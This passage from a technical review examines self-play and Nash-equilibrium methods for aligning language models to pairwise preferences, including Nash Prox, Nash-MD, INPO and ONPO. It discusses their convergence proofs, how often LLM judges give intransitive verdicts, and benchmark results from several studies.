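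Growing batches require many more comparisons as the target suboptimality shrinks. With one prompt and a separate parameter for each response, halving the target doubles the number of steps and quadruples the number of comparisons. In the general setting with many prompts, halving it takes four times as many steps and 16 times as many comparisons. Reducing variance by pairing responses and using larger groups should therefore help more in self-play than against a fixed reward. But because the proof bounds only the size of the opponent's shift, it doesn't account for random errors partly canceling, so real training may not need growing batches.

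### Proximal steps and Nash Prox

The proximal-point method avoids the condition on β by solving a series of easier games. Round k adds a second penalty, (β/η) KL(π ‖ π_k), for moving away from the previous round's policy π_k. This raises the total penalty strength to β(1 + 1/η), which is large enough for the theorem to apply when η is small enough. At the final equilibrium the policy no longer changes between rounds, so the extra penalty vanishes and the policy is the equilibrium of the original game.

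If self-play solves each round's game almost exactly, the divergence from the equilibrium falls by a factor of 1 + η/2 per round. Raising the total penalty from 0.04 to 1 requires η = 1/24. At that value, cutting the divergence tenfold takes about 112 rounds, each a full run of self-play. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the combined method needs the same order of steps and comparisons as plain self-play, without the lower limit on β.

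Nash Prox is the practical version. It uses the online IPO loss with two anchors, the reference model and a target model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's. The slowly moving target replaces π_k, so training doesn't need separate rounds.

Tiapkin and colleagues first tested Nash Prox on a synthetic game with random contexts and preferences that no Bradley–Terry model fits. Averaged over 25 runs, Nash Prox reached lower suboptimality than online IPO, online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, all of which had suboptimality that rose at times during training. They then trained Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter judge and used a separate 27-billion-parameter model to compare the results. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4%, with margins of error of 1.7 points. They left Nash-MD and EGPO out of this comparison because their implementations would have needed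 roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

The language-model result shows that a second anchor helps, but the experiment didn't measure circling, so it doesn't show that the anchor helps by preventing it. A moving target also smooths out noise and limits how fast the policy changes, and both effects can be useful even with a fixed reward.

### Mixing the opponent with the reference model

At each step, Nash-MD forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model, proportional to π_t^{1−ηβ} π_ref^{ηβ}, and updates from that mixture to improve the win rate against it. The penalised rule given earlier starts from the same mixture but uses π_t as the opponent. Munos and colleagues proved that with exact preferences and shrinking step sizes, the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_T) from the equilibrium π* is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after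 about 80 steps at β = 1 and about 50,000 steps at β = 0.04.

A language model can't sample from this mixture exactly, so implementations mix the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. They also use a fixed mixing weight where the theory uses ηβ, which changes the fixed point. Calandriello and colleagues show that at the new fixed point, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty. If the reference model has a weight of 1/4, the mixture's effective β is a third larger. The trained policy is the best reply to the mixture under the original penalty.

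Light mixing seemed to help in the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues. The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred each Nash-MD policy to the one trained by plain self-play.

| Weight of the reference model | Preferred to plain self-play |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 21.1% |

The dip at 0.25 has no obvious explanation, which suggests that differences of a few points between runs are noise. The steep decline at high weights is much clearer.

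Calandriello and colleagues applied the same idea to online IPO. Their IPO-MD draws both responses from the mixture and minimises the usual IPO loss. It has the same fixed point as Nash-MD with the same mixing weight, but averages its updates over responses from the mixture rather than from the policy. They compared six methods on summarising news articles, with a 3-billion-parameter judge and three runs per method, and used PaLM 2 for the final comparisons. One of the methods, SLiC, replaces the squared loss with a hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair apart once the gap is large enough.

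| Method | Win rate against online IPO | Win rate against reward-based RL |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | – | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 48.5% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | 39.2% | 72.7% |
| Online SLiC | 39.2% | 72.8% |
| Nash-MD | 37.9% | 72.9% |
| Reward-based RL | 20.9% | – |

The gap between online IPO and IPO-MD is smaller than the spread between runs, so mixing made no detectable difference to IPO. The last column probably makes reward-based RL look worse than it is. Calandriello and colleagues chose the RL checkpoint first, selecting its penalty by performance against the untrained model after 10,000 steps. They then searched up to 30,000 steps of every other method for the checkpoint that did best against the RL checkpoint.

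### No-regret and optimistic updates

INPO, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, introduced, returns to the current policy as the opponent. It follows the penalised rule from the start of this section, which is a form of online mirror descent, a standard no-regret method. For each pair sampled from π_t, with winner y_w and loser y_l, it minimises

(log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − ηβ log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] − (1 − ηβ) log[π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)] − η/2)².

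Unlike SPPO, INPO doesn't need estimated win rates, only which response in each pair was preferred. Zhang and colleagues proved that its last policy converges at a rate of 1/T over T iterations, provided that no response's probability moves too far from its value under the reference model. Last-iterate convergence therefore doesn't require the mixed opponent used in Nash-MD.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ONPO, which drops the KL penalty. Each round updates an auxiliary policy with the latest win rates, then takes a second step in the same direction, predicting that the next round's win rates will be similar. In the three-response cycle with η = 1, the second step changes the 1.5% growth per round to 1.6% shrinkage.

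Zhang and colleagues prove a result only for the average policy. They measure this policy by its duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against it exceeds 1/2. For plain mirror descent, the gap is at most 4√(D/T), where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. For ONPO, they state a bound of 4√D/T.

The stated ONPO bound can't hold when D is large. Suppose one response always wins and the starting policy writes it with probability e^{−100}, which is not unusual for a specific text of 100 tokens. Then D = 100, and ONPO's prescribed step size of 1/2 raises that response's log-odds by 1/4 per round. After 400 rounds the response has only reached even odds, so it still beats the average policy more than 99% of the time, and the gap is close to 1 when the stated bound is 0.1. Replacing √D with D gives 4D/T, which fits this example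 and keeps the faster 1/T rate.

The rates matter little for the INPO experiments because these ran for three rounds. With T = 3, even 4√(D/T) exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, unless D is below about 0.19. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with preferences from a pairwise judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are adjusted for length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, INPO study | Arena-Hard, INPO study | AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO study | Arena-Hard, ONPO study |
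|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| ONPO | – | – | 48.6 | 36.4 |

SPPO's AlpacaEval score differs by 5.7 points between the two studies, although largely the same team ran both. That difference is larger than ONPO's 4.4-point lead over INPO on that model. ONPO's lead is more convincing on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where it scored 42.8 to INPO's 35.3 on AlpacaEval and 29.7 to INPO's 25.3 on Arena-Hard.

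Cyclic preferences explain little of INPO's large advantage over iterative DPO. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pairwise judge with a scalar reward model, whose preferences can't form cycles, INPO still led by 37.6 to 28.3 on AlpacaEval and by 34.7 to 24.2 on Arena-Hard. Removing the KL penalty, on which the last-iterate proof depends, lowered INPO's score by only about one point on each benchmark. The training pairs also departed from the derivation, which requires two independent samples. They were instead the best and worst of eight responses, picked by a small tournament.

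### Several opponents

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training against a single opponent causes oscillation, and proposes a game with many opponents. In its method, MNPO, the opponents are either earlier checkpoints of the same policy or policies trained with different reward models. If all players share one judge, the average policy approaches an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. With different judges, the game is no longer constant-sum and convergence is not guaranteed.

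In the checkpoint version, the loss compares two responses from the current policy. It uses only the log-probabilities of earlier checkpoints, as extra anchors, so in practice the method is closer to Nash Prox than to playing the current policy against its earlier versions.

After three rounds of training from Gemma-2-9B-it, the checkpoint version scored 57.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 56.1 and 48.0 for INPO. GPT-5-mini graded the responses. The best AlpacaEval score with several reward models was 59.6. A scalar reward model supplied the preferences for the checkpoint version, so its gains can't come from handling cyclic preferences either. Wu, Huang and colleagues also highlight a score of 3.3% on the 2024 AIME, where every baseline scored zero, but that is one problem out of 30.

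### Sampling and reference choices over many rounds

Developers often change the reference model and the source of the responses between rounds. Chen and colleagues analysed both choices for IPO. In their model, each round solves the IPO problem completely:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^{1−α} exp(P(y ≻ µ_t)/β), with µ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀.

Here α is the weight of the current policy in the reference, and λ is the share of opponents drawn from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source π₀. In the three-response cycle with uniform π_ref and π₀, they prove that the policy oscillates without settling if

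α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With a fixed reference (α = 0), opponents from the current policy (λ = 1) and 80% preferences, this happens when β is below 0.17. If α = 1, it happens at any β because no fixed reference anchors the policy. For arbitrary preferences, training provably converges when α + λ‖K‖/(2β) < 1, where ‖K‖ is the largest factor by which K can stretch a vector.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller α, a smaller λ or a stronger penalty. The advice about α holds if β stays the same, but changing α also changes where training ends. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t in the rule gives π ∝ π_ref exp(P(y ≻ µ)/(β(1 − α))), so the effective penalty is β(1 − α). With an effective penalty of 0.04, training in this example oscillates under a fixed reference (α = 0, β = 0.04) but converges with α = 0.99 and β = 4. The second setting is INPO's rule with a step size of 0.25. Letting the reference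 follow the policy can therefore stabilise training, as long as some weight stays on the original model and β rises to compensate.

When preferences are strongly transitive, the policy can collapse onto a single response. Chen and colleagues prove that with α = 1 the policy ends up always writing the top response. With α below 1 it can still come arbitrarily close to this, depending on the ratio λ/(β(1 − α)). In simulations on preference matrices built from HelpSteer ratings, raising α or λ/β increased the average oscillation on the cyclic matrices and drove the policy's entropy, a measure of its diversity, towards zero on the transitive ones. Transitive matrices were far more common, so loss of diversity is probably a more frequent problem than oscillation. Ordinary reward maximisation also collapses as its penalty vanishes, so self-play isn't the cause.

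### How intransitive judges are

The case for these methods is weaker if real judges rarely produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured this on AlpacaEval instructions, comparing responses from three models at a time and averaging the judge's verdicts over both presentation orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5% when they were close. The second figure is more relevant to training, where all the responses come from one policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in every setting, close to the 25% expected from random verdicts. Both judges are old, and stronger ones may be intransitive less often.

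A more accurate judge can still produce more cycles. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, letting the judge reason before ranking two responses made it more accurate but also more intransitive. Rewording the judge's instructions doesn't seem to help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited improvement.

Preference cycles mostly disappear when preferences are averaged over all instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences among 20 models contained no cycles. The Gemma results are consistent with this. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time, and online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model predicts from these rates that Nash Prox beats online IPO 56.2% of the time, close to the measured 56.3%.

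If preferences are this close to transitive, online DPO or a good reward model refitted to fresh samples may do nearly as well as a method designed to find equilibria. However, preferences that look nearly transitive when averaged over many prompts can still be cyclic on individual prompts, and a policy could in principle cycle on each of those prompts separately. Detecting this would require tracking the policy's response probabilities on single prompts over time, which none of these language-model experiments did.
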